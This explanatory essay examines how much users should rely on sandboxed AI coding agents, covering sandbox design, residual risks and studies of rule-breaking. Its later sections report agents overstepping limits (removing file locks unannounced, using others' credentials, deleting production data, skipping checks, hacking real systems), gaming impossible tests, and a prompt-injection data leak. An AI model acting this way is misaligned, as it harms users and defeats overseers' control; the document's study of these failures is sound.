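# Why users only partly trust AI agents that run in a sandbox, and how to match reliance to risk

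## Trust, reliance and the work people hand to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes make mistakes or break their instructions, so many users run them inside a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, whatever it tries. Researchers have recently begun to study how much people rely on agents under such limits and how much they should, building on decades of work on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation.

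A developer who maintains the software of a small online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the monthly sales report takes ten minutes to load, and to fix it. The agent works in a sandbox on her laptop. It can read and change only this project's files, and it can connect to a site that supplies code libraries and to the company's own servers, which the project's tests need. The live database of customer orders is on one of those servers, and the project's settings file contains its password. She has typed an instruction never to touch the database. The job may take an hour, and she has to decide how much of that time to spend watching the agent and how closely to review its changes.

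### Actions, and four ways to run an agent

The agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program that surrounds it. The model receives the developer's request together with some of the project's files, then writes a request of its own, such as to run a command or replace certain lines. The program carries out that request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one. This repeats until the model writes a closing report. Each request that the program carries out is one action.

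An agent's actions vary widely in how much they change and whether they can be undone. Opening a file changes nothing, while a single command can start a script that rebuilds the whole project. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the documentation for its code editor, warns that restoring the project's files does not reverse finished commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. A user has time to ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but if an agent deletes a table of orders, the harm is done before anyone reads about it.

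The model receives the order about the production database as text, and the surrounding program does not enforce it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, says in its documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Microsoft likewise writes, "Instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement." A sandbox rule that blocked the connection would enforce the developer's "never".

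There are four basic ways to run an agent:

- The agent asks before it acts. A permission prompt shows the user the command or edit, and nothing happens until she approves. Claude Code launched with a cautious default of this kind, under which every file write and every shell command needed approval.
- The agent works in a sandbox with auto-approve switched on. Its actions run without a permission prompt, and the operating system refuses any that reach past the boundary.
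- An automated reviewer, a separate model, allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and has since made it the default on several of its plans.
- Nothing checks the agent. Its actions run at once, with whatever access the user's own account has. The option that starts Claude Code this way has the word "dangerously" in its name, yet 25% of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Some of those sessions may run inside a sandbox or on a disposable machine, so the figure does not measure how many people work without any protection.

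These arrangements can overlap because approval settings determine whether an action needs someone's consent, while a sandbox determines which files and networks the action can reach. Anthropic's documentation describes the sandbox and the automated reviewer as independent controls that users can combine. The developer has chosen a sandbox with auto-approve, so she doesn't have to answer permission prompts, but she still has to judge the agent's work.

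### Trust and reliance

Suppose she starts the agent and goes to lunch. A colleague might conclude that she trusts it, and the colleague might be wrong.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the later research starts from, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the user's behaviour, including which tasks she hands over and how much of the result she leaves unchecked. In the model that Lee and See took from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

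Circumstances often keep people from relying on an agent they trust, or push them to rely on one they don't. A developer who thinks well of the agent may still write a two-line fix herself because explaining the problem would take longer. If she doubts the agent, she may still hand it a sales report because she has a deadline and nobody else is free. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect how closely reliance follows trust. People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't, but the link is too loose to treat either trust or reliance as a measure of the other.

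Researchers can measure reliance directly by counting the commands a user approves or the changes she accepts unread, but to learn about trust they mostly have to ask. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people who make decisions with AI help, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust ratings do not show whether those people rely on the AI when they should. Developers who report low trust in agents in a survey may therefore still use them heavily, or even carelessly.

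Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) is the source of the standard names for two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse, which here does not mean malicious use, is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and so failing to monitor it or making poor decisions because of it. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators refused to work with automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

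For the developer, overreliance would mean accepting a faster report that silently leaves out refunded orders. Underreliance would mean rewriting a sound fix by hand, or reading sixty harmless file searches one at a time. Underreliance is easy to overlook because it causes no incident.

### Calibrated reliance

If an agent is dependable at some things and not at others, users are right to trust it only in part, provided they trust it with the things it does dependably. Partial trust is therefore not just a temporary stage that will end when agents improve.

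Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) made this idea measurable in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. In their method, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, then decides again. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. From the rest, they calculate how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the AI's advice is wrong.

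Someone who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first rate and zero on the second, and someone who rejects everything gets the reverse, though neither has shown any judgement. For the same reason, the share of suggestions a user accepts is not very informative on its own. A 90% acceptance rate is excellent if the rejected 10% contains the errors and poor otherwise.

The definition assumes that the person can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all errors are random, people have no basis for judging case by case when to trust the AI. On performance alone, the best policy is then to rely on it always if it does better on average than the person, and never if it does worse. How to rely on agents in practice depends largely on which kind of error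 they make and whether users can anticipate it.

The definition fits agents poorly in other ways too. The developer usually has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's, because she handed over the task to avoid working one out. The result may also be four hundred changed lines, most of them fine, rather than a single right or wrong answer. And errors differ in severity, though a clumsy variable name and a deleted customer record both count as "incorrect". Calibrated reliance on an agent therefore has to account for both the likelihood and the severity of errors. It is high where the agent is dependable or its errors do little harm, and low otherwise. Chu and Huang (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that even dependable work can deserve a check when a mistake would be severe enough.

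Lee and See's terms for how well trust matches an agent are useful because they separate faults that feel the same to the user. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. It has good resolution when a real difference in capability produces a comparable difference in trust. It is specific when it applies to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. A developer who rates her agent "pretty good" across the board might be right on average and still have poor resolution, since she would watch it as closely when it rewrites a help page as when it changes how the shop calculates tax.

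Giving a coding agent one blanket rating is especially risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that they do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. A human colleague's success at a hard task is decent evidence that they can do an easier one, but an agent's success is weaker evidence, so a developer has less reason to extend trust from one kind of job to another.

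### What trust rests on

So far trust has appeared as a single quantity, but the most widely used account of where it comes from divides it into parts. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a paper about managers and employees, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that a person judges another's trustworthiness on three grounds.

Ability is the set of skills that lets someone succeed in a particular domain. Ability in one domain does not automatically carry over to another. For example, a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but keep him away from its most important customer. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because someone can be consistently self-serving. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. The three can vary independently, and a perceived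 lack of any one of them can undermine trust. A well-meaning mentor may damage a junior colleague's career by misreading office politics, and a brilliant mentor with no attachment to the colleague may reveal what she said in confidence.

These categories may not fit software, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties whom others see as acting with a will of their own. Lee and See avoid this problem by replacing ability with performance (what the machine does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether the way it operates suits the situation and makes sense to the user), and benevolence with purpose (whether people use the machine for what its designers intended and whether the user knows that intention). Good will is then a quality of the people who built the machine.

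For the developer, ability is whether the agent can repair the report without breaking something else. Integrity is whether it keeps to the limits she stated, especially the one about the production database. Integrity is a more prominent ground for trust with agents than with an autopilot, since nobody gives an autopilot rules in plain English that it might disregard. Benevolence, or purpose, concerns whose ends the agent's actions serve. The company that sells the agent has its own interests, and an attacker can use prompt injection to turn the agent towards the attacker's ends, by planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads while working.

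A sandbox provides none of these grounds for trust. It does not make the agent a better programmer, give its makers better motives, or make it harder to mislead. If the agent writes a calculation that drops refunded orders, the result is just as wrong inside the sandbox, and the sandbox cannot detect the error.

Integrity is the less obvious case, because a sandbox can produce the same conduct that integrity would. Suppose the developer tightened the boundary to block all connections to the production database. A month without an incident would then be no evidence that the agent obeys her order, because it had no opportunity to break it. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that when an organisation has strong controls, observers may attribute good conduct to the controls, which can hold back the growth of trust. If a log of blocked connections showed that the agent had tried to reach the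 production database eleven times, the developer would have evidence that it disobeys her order. But she would get that evidence by watching the agent, and an empty log would still cover only the rules that the boundary enforces.

A sandbox lowers the risk a person perceives in relying on an agent. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs her trust in the other party against the risk she perceives in the situation, and goes ahead if her trust is greater. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, uses the same comparison to reconcile their definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable with Lee and See's definition of it as an attitude. Because the sandbox lowers the risk, a developer can reasonably leave the agent running while she goes to lunch, even if she trusts it no more than she did before she switched the sandbox on. Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation without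 trust, which is possible when outside controls leave a person with little to lose.

That reasoning holds only for harms the sandbox can contain, and sandboxes have gaps. Hers lets the agent reach the company's servers and read a file containing the password, so the order about the production database works only if the agent obeys it. The shop also can't use the repaired report until she merges it into the live software. The code then runs outside the sandbox on real orders, with any mistakes she didn't catch.

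## What a sandbox stops and what it leaves open

Makers of coding agents build their sandboxes from existing operating system tools for restricting programs, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. When the shop developer's agent requests a run of the project's tests, the program around the model starts the tests under restrictions, and any program the tests launch inherits those restrictions.

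According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code checks its permission rules against the text of a command before the command runs, whereas the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even when a command does more than its name suggests. For example, one short command to run tests can start dozens of scripts that the user has never read.

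### The parts of the boundary

In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default write only inside the project folder, but they can read almost the whole computer. Anthropic points out that this includes the places where developers commonly keep cloud passwords and server login keys, unless the user blocks access to them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also limits writing to the project folder and some temporary folders. Within the project, the folder that holds the version history stays read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox in Microsoft's editor, VS Code, limits reading as well as writing and protects server keys. The shop developer's sandbox lets commands read only the project, a limit she would have had to set up herself in Claude Code.

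The network limits differ even more. Claude Code starts with no permitted sites and shows a permission prompt the first time a command needs a new one. All traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against the list of permitted ones. The proxy does not look inside encrypted connections, so it can detect that a command is contacting a code-hosting site but not what the command is sending there. Codex starts with the network switched off. In VS Code, turning on the sandbox does not block outgoing connections by default, and the user has to configure that separately. Two developers whose agents both run in a sandbox may therefore have quite different protection.

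A sandbox needs limits on both files and the network, because neither is enough alone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with free network access could send a user's server keys to an attacker. An agent with free access to files could change the system to gain network access.

Passwords and other credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox. Codex's cloud version makes them available while it prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent begins work. Claude Code's web version keeps the user's code-hosting credential in a separate program outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload changes, that program attaches the credential only after checking that the changes are going to the right branch of the project. Protection is weaker on a user's own computer. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit the settings of the program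 that started them, including any passwords stored there, and Microsoft warns that its sandbox does not protect credentials that the user deliberately passes in.

When the agent needs something outside the boundary, the user normally has to decide. If a command fails in Claude Code because of the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, which requires approval under the ordinary permission rules. A strict setting prevents these retries. Codex asks before it edits files outside the project or uses the network, and users can send those requests to an automated reviewer instead. The reviewer examines only actions that would have needed approval anyway, so actions that stay inside the sandbox go ahead without review.

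The sandbox in Claude Code covers only the commands that the agent runs. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules. Add-on programs that connect the agent to other services run on the user's computer without restriction, and when Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. For fully unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends enclosing the whole agent, for example in a container (a sealed-off environment for running software) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

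### What the makers claim

Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025 largely to reduce approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve one harmless action after another. The company reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use. The announcement doesn't say how much harm the sandbox prevented or how much still occurred, so developers have to look elsewhere to learn what they can safely leave unwatched.

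The same post claims that with sandboxing even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated, and cannot impact overall user security". Anthropic's documentation is now more cautious, saying that the sandbox reduces risk but is "not a complete isolation boundary". It adds that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read, and any with write access to the project can damage it.

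Microsoft says its sandbox complements approval checks rather than replacing them, and tells users not to treat it as a virtual machine or a standalone security boundary. OpenAI recommends its container setup only for projects the user trusts, because a malicious project could still steal anything available inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials. These cautious descriptions fit the record better than the 2025 claim, as Anthropic's own later experience with a data leak illustrates.

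### Harm that a working sandbox allows

Residual risk is the chance and size of the harm that remains after every safeguard has acted. A sandbox leaves five kinds of residual risk, and four of them can occur while the sandbox works exactly as the user configured it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems that dealt with people or acted for them, and several of those cases serve as examples here. They are not evidence of how common each kind is, because the collection depends on what journalists and others reported.

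An agent can still destroy things inside the sandbox that it has permission to change. One user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Cowork confines the agent to folders the user selects, but this doesn't protect the contents of those folders. The shop developer could lose a morning's unsaved changes in the same way. The usual protection is to keep copies outside the sandbox, and Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletions.

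Other harm comes through access that the user granted. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent in the editor Cursor that deleted the company PocketOS's production database and its backups in about nine seconds while doing routine work on a test system. The agent used a credential that was intended for managing web domains but could also delete live data. A sandbox that permits a connection lets destructive requests through as well as routine ones. The developer's agent could make the same mistake with the order database, whose password it can read. She could give it a copy of the database with invented customers, or a read-only password.

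People can also hand over access without noticing. When an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned a bug to the company's Kiro agent, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated permissions and could skip the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It then decided to delete and recreate an environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

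Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a leak from Cowork, reported by an outside researcher, in which the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The agent followed hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder. It read other files in the folder and sent them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox allowed both actions because the agent was free to read the folder and Cowork cannot function without that service.

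Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted addresses as a filter on where data could go. After the leak it concluded that permitting an address lets the agent use every function there, and it changed the product so that only requests belonging to the user's own session get through. The same problem arises when a developer permits a large code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library. Anyone can publish on such a site, so an agent that can also read the shop's sales figures could publish them there. Each step stays within the sandbox's limits, and a person who approves actions one at a time can miss the combination just as easily.

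The last kind of harm that a working sandbox permits is faulty work. The agent at Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The mistake was a silent defect, an error that ordinary checks do not reveal. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the software caught it, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

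The developer can reduce the other three kinds of harm by narrowing the boundary, with fewer writable folders, a password that grants less access and a shorter list of allowed sites, but this does nothing about faulty work.

### When the boundary fails

The fifth kind of residual risk is a boundary that the user believes in but that is missing, misconfigured or broken. If Claude Code cannot start its sandbox because the computer lacks a required component or runs an unsupported system, it shows a warning and by default runs commands without one. Organisations that depend on the sandbox can change a setting so that the program does not start in such cases. Anthropic's separate tool for wrapping the whole agent starts with very tight limits if its settings file is missing, and Anthropic warns users that a clean start does not prove their settings loaded. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, security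 researchers also reported three vulnerabilities, since fixed, that let code in a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project's folder.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more serious failures that occurred while they were testing their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), the models had found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox itself.

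Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests, more than 141,000 runs according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during practice exercises run with an outside testing firm, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models stole login credentials and uploaded malicious software to real code repositories. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) cautions that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases are not equally serious, and attributes Anthropic's to human error.

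The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. No boundary failed. As with the deletion of the PocketOS database, the actions were possible because people had granted the necessary access.

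OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged that the incidents had gone further than they first reported. They attributed much of the trouble to small operational mistakes and to test problems that were very hard or impossible, which led the agents to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

These cases are poor evidence about what might happen on the developer's laptop. The testers asked the models to hack, and in the Anthropic and Institute cases they had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for cyberattacks. The cases are better evidence about how easily people misjudge a boundary. Specialists were testing abilities they knew were dangerous, and some of them were wrong about whether the environment was closed. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress,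 the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April 2026, about three months before the company discovered it. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement. A developer who configures a sandbox once, between other tasks, has even less reason to treat a month without visible problems as proof that it works.

The testers also couldn't count on the model to tell whether its environment was real. According to the same letter, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

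The changes that followed were mostly to boundaries and monitoring. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with tighter containment, closer monitoring and new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers to work primarily on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect behaviour this severe. It has added tests for that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

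Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute is building controls that restrict when agents can reach the internet, and live monitoring intended to block harmful activity before it reaches outside systems. It also reports that OpenAI is working with Irregular on guidance for containing models during tests. Live monitoring would help with a misconfigured boundary, because from the inside it looks the same as a working one until someone checks what is passing through it.

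### Why users widen the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox takes little effort to set up. Anthropic rates the effort as minimal on a Mac and low on Linux, where the user first installs two small packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, may have to adjust a security setting. Options that enclose more usually take more work. Anthropic rates the ready-made container as medium effort and a virtual machine as high. However, a session on a virtual machine that Anthropic hosts needs no setup, though it requires a subscription and usually a connected GitHub account.

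Most of the difficulty comes later, when the sandbox gets in the way of ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Suppose the shop's tests start a practice database with Docker, a common tool for running software in containers. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests adding it to a list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and suggests the same for some popular cloud tools that can fail on a Mac. This lets the developer's tests run, but it also puts a powerful tool outside the boundary.

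She would be unlikely to reverse that decision, because nothing alerts her when the sandbox is too loose and the job finishes normally. If it is too tight, a command fails within seconds and she has to fix the problem before the agent can continue. A user who adjusts the settings only when something goes wrong will therefore keep adding permissions and almost never remove any, even if she is careful about each one.

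The products offer narrower exceptions, but these take more thought. If a tool needs to save a file outside the sandbox's permitted area, Anthropic recommends permitting that one folder over letting the tool run outside the sandbox. Codex users can also add permitted folders, or write a rule for one type of command, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* says is often better than broadly expanding access. Microsoft asks users to examine each request to leave the sandbox rather than routinely widen access to finish a task. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits the network destinations it expects, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A company can assign staff to maintain such a list, but a developer working alone has to do it during other work, such as repairing a report.

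Claude Code lets an organisation require the sandbox on every developer's computer and lock the list of permitted sites. But it combines the organisation's list of exempt commands with each developer's own, so a developer can always add another command that runs outside the sandbox.

Sandbox designers make similar compromises. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, which isolated it more thoroughly, but Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine, so that the agent could still answer the user and help find the fault. It also moved out the add-on programs that run on the user's computer, because they were harder to inspect inside the virtual machine and often broke when it changed. The virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs, and Anthropic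 judged that moving the agent itself outside reduced security only minimally.

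## How often agents break stated rules, and why users cannot foresee when

Only the agent's obedience protects the live database. Whether the shop developer can sensibly leave the agent alone for an hour therefore depends on how often agents break orders like hers, and on whether she can tell beforehand which jobs carry that risk.

### Fifty tasks at 98%

If an agent keeps a rule in 98% of tasks, and the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 50 tasks is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). A user who hands over ten tasks a day reaches 50 in a working week. Even an agent that kept the rule in 99.9% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of breaking it at least once in 50.

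The same compounding happens within a single task with many requirements. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents both produce working code and follow a project's engineering rules. The best-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the coding tool Cline, met about 70% of the stand-alone requirements but passed the full checklist in only 19% of tasks.

The 64% figure depends on the strong assumption that violations are independent across tasks. If an agent instead has a 2% chance of misreading the rule at the outset, and breaks it in all 50 tasks only if it misreads it, its average compliance is still 98% and the expected number of violations is still one. But the chance of at least one violation falls from 64% to 2%.

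Real agents seem to behave more like this all-or-nothing case. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied context files, which are text files of standing instructions that developers write and an agent loads at the start of each session. They used a language model to generate a checking script for each instruction, then ran the scripts on changes that agents had made in 268 software projects. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every change checked, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some but not all. Part of that split may be an artefact, because an instruction that applied to a single change could only be followed either in every change or in none.

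If an agent always ignores an instruction about build commands or coding conventions, the developer will see it in the first changes she reviews, because such instructions apply to nearly every job. Context files consist largely of instructions like these. But her instruction about the database applies only when the agent has some reason to connect, so her reviews may never show whether the agent obeys it.

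### Success rates and consistency

An agent's usual score is the share of test tasks it completes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built on simulated customer service, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. If an agent completes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, its pass^k on that task is p^k.

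Two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half has a success rate of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with an even chance of completing any task on every attempt also has a success rate of 50%, but its pass^8 is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. A user can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but she cannot predict from experience which job the second will fail next. When Yao and colleagues published, gpt-4o completed fewer than half of their tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

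Models have improved a great deal since then, but their consistency has improved much less. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had verified. They ran each agent on each task five times with the same instructions, and switched off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could.

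Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because both are perfectly repeatable. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Scores were low for all 15 models, so an agent that can do a task often fails to do it again. Over the 24 months of releases, an overall reliability score that combined consistency with two other qualities rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones, although accuracy rose a good deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways of solving a problem.

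The researchers also found that rephrasing the same request could change whether many models succeeded, although the newest models were generally somewhat steadier. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished. Recent models' ratings match their average success rate better than older models' ratings did, but on the general tasks they are no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they are worse. Asking an agent whether it is sure is therefore a weak check on any particular job.

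Recent models violated the customer-service rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study does not cover the strongest systems now available.

Task length also shows the gap between average and dependable performance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. That is roughly a tenth of METR's figure, though the two numbers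 may refer to different models and the half hour applies only to some tasks. METR has since put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A user should expect an agent with a five-hour time horizon to fail about half of its five-hour tasks, so the horizon is no reason to leave it alone for that long.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

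Users usually lose time when a task fails, but they can lose data when an agent takes a dangerous action. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and attributes dangerous actions to four possible causes.

Its account begins with overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what she would approve. Every past incident that Anthropic cites to introduce the log is of this kind. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token for a code-hosting site to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database, which is close to what the shop developer fears.

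An agent can also misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. The third possible cause is prompt injection, and the last is a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment of this kind in practice, though it checks every model for it before release.

The break-ins of summer 2026 were serious, but they do not clearly contradict that last statement. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to solve the test tasks their operators had set, which by Anthropic's definitions is closer to overeagerness than to pursuing a private goal.

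Anthropic also describes cases adapted from the log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.
- An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other credentials.
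- A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.
- A command to release software failed an automatic check. The agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

### Why each step looks sensible

In all of these cases the request was ordinary, and the danger arose when the agent met an obstacle or a gap in the instructions. The user could not have foreseen the action without foreseeing the obstacle or gap. People also want agents to get past failed logins and broken commands, and an agent that stopped at every one would be little use. Anthropic says overeager actions are hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning behind them.

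Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user from that point while the agent under test carried on the work. They steered each session towards a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that someone had locked against changes. In another, its own login failed while a colleague's credentials were in a nearby file. In the third, the user only asked questions, and the researchers watched whether the agent changed anything.

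When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the file locked, it announced that it would restore permission to write to it. The attempt failed, and the model correctly identified a second lock as the reason. It removed that lock too, made its edit and worked through another sixty messages without telling the user what it had unlocked. Lim and Neo point out that to someone reading the log, removing the safeguard would look like repairing a file. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had the chance to use the colleague's credentials, it wrote that "switching accounts might be risky" and in the next sentence decided to try it.

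The scenario affected the results far more than the model did. Depending on the model, agents got round the locked file in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, made changes when the user had only asked a question in 6 to 31, and used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6. The model that broke the rule most often was GPT-5.6 Terra for the locked file, Moonshot's Kimi K3 for questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro for credentials. A developer who switches models may therefore see fewer violations of one kind but more of another that she hasn't learned to watch for.

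An agent could reasonably take an unexplained file lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got round the lock in any session. Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one of them it described the rule as "a hard constraint" before concluding that it had to work around it.

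How often an agent oversteps also depends on the program that runs the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products on 500 scenarios with harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy a folder that held some junk files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials along with the junk. Across all scenarios, OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model it used. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so users can't reliably predict how a model will behave in one tool from their experience with it in another.

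Model developers have published similar cases, several of which Lim and Neo collect. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as excessively proactive. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had, on rare occasions, got round a block on certain commands by renaming them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, asked only to keep a job running, had copied access tokens to another computer to restart it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These cases are compatible with the falling violation rates in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks, because a short exchange about a refund offers fewer obstacles to get round than hours of unattended work.

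### Rules that agents read and still break

Agents sometimes break rules because they haven't read them, but they also break rules they have been shown. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) covers four coding agents working on open-source projects that restrict AI-written contributions. Without reminders, the agents committed 248 violations, and in 242 of them the agent had never opened the file containing the rule. Putting the rule into the prompt helped when the rule required an extra step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code, but hardly helped when the rule was an outright ban. Three of the four agents never refused the work, even when the prompt quoted the ban word for word.

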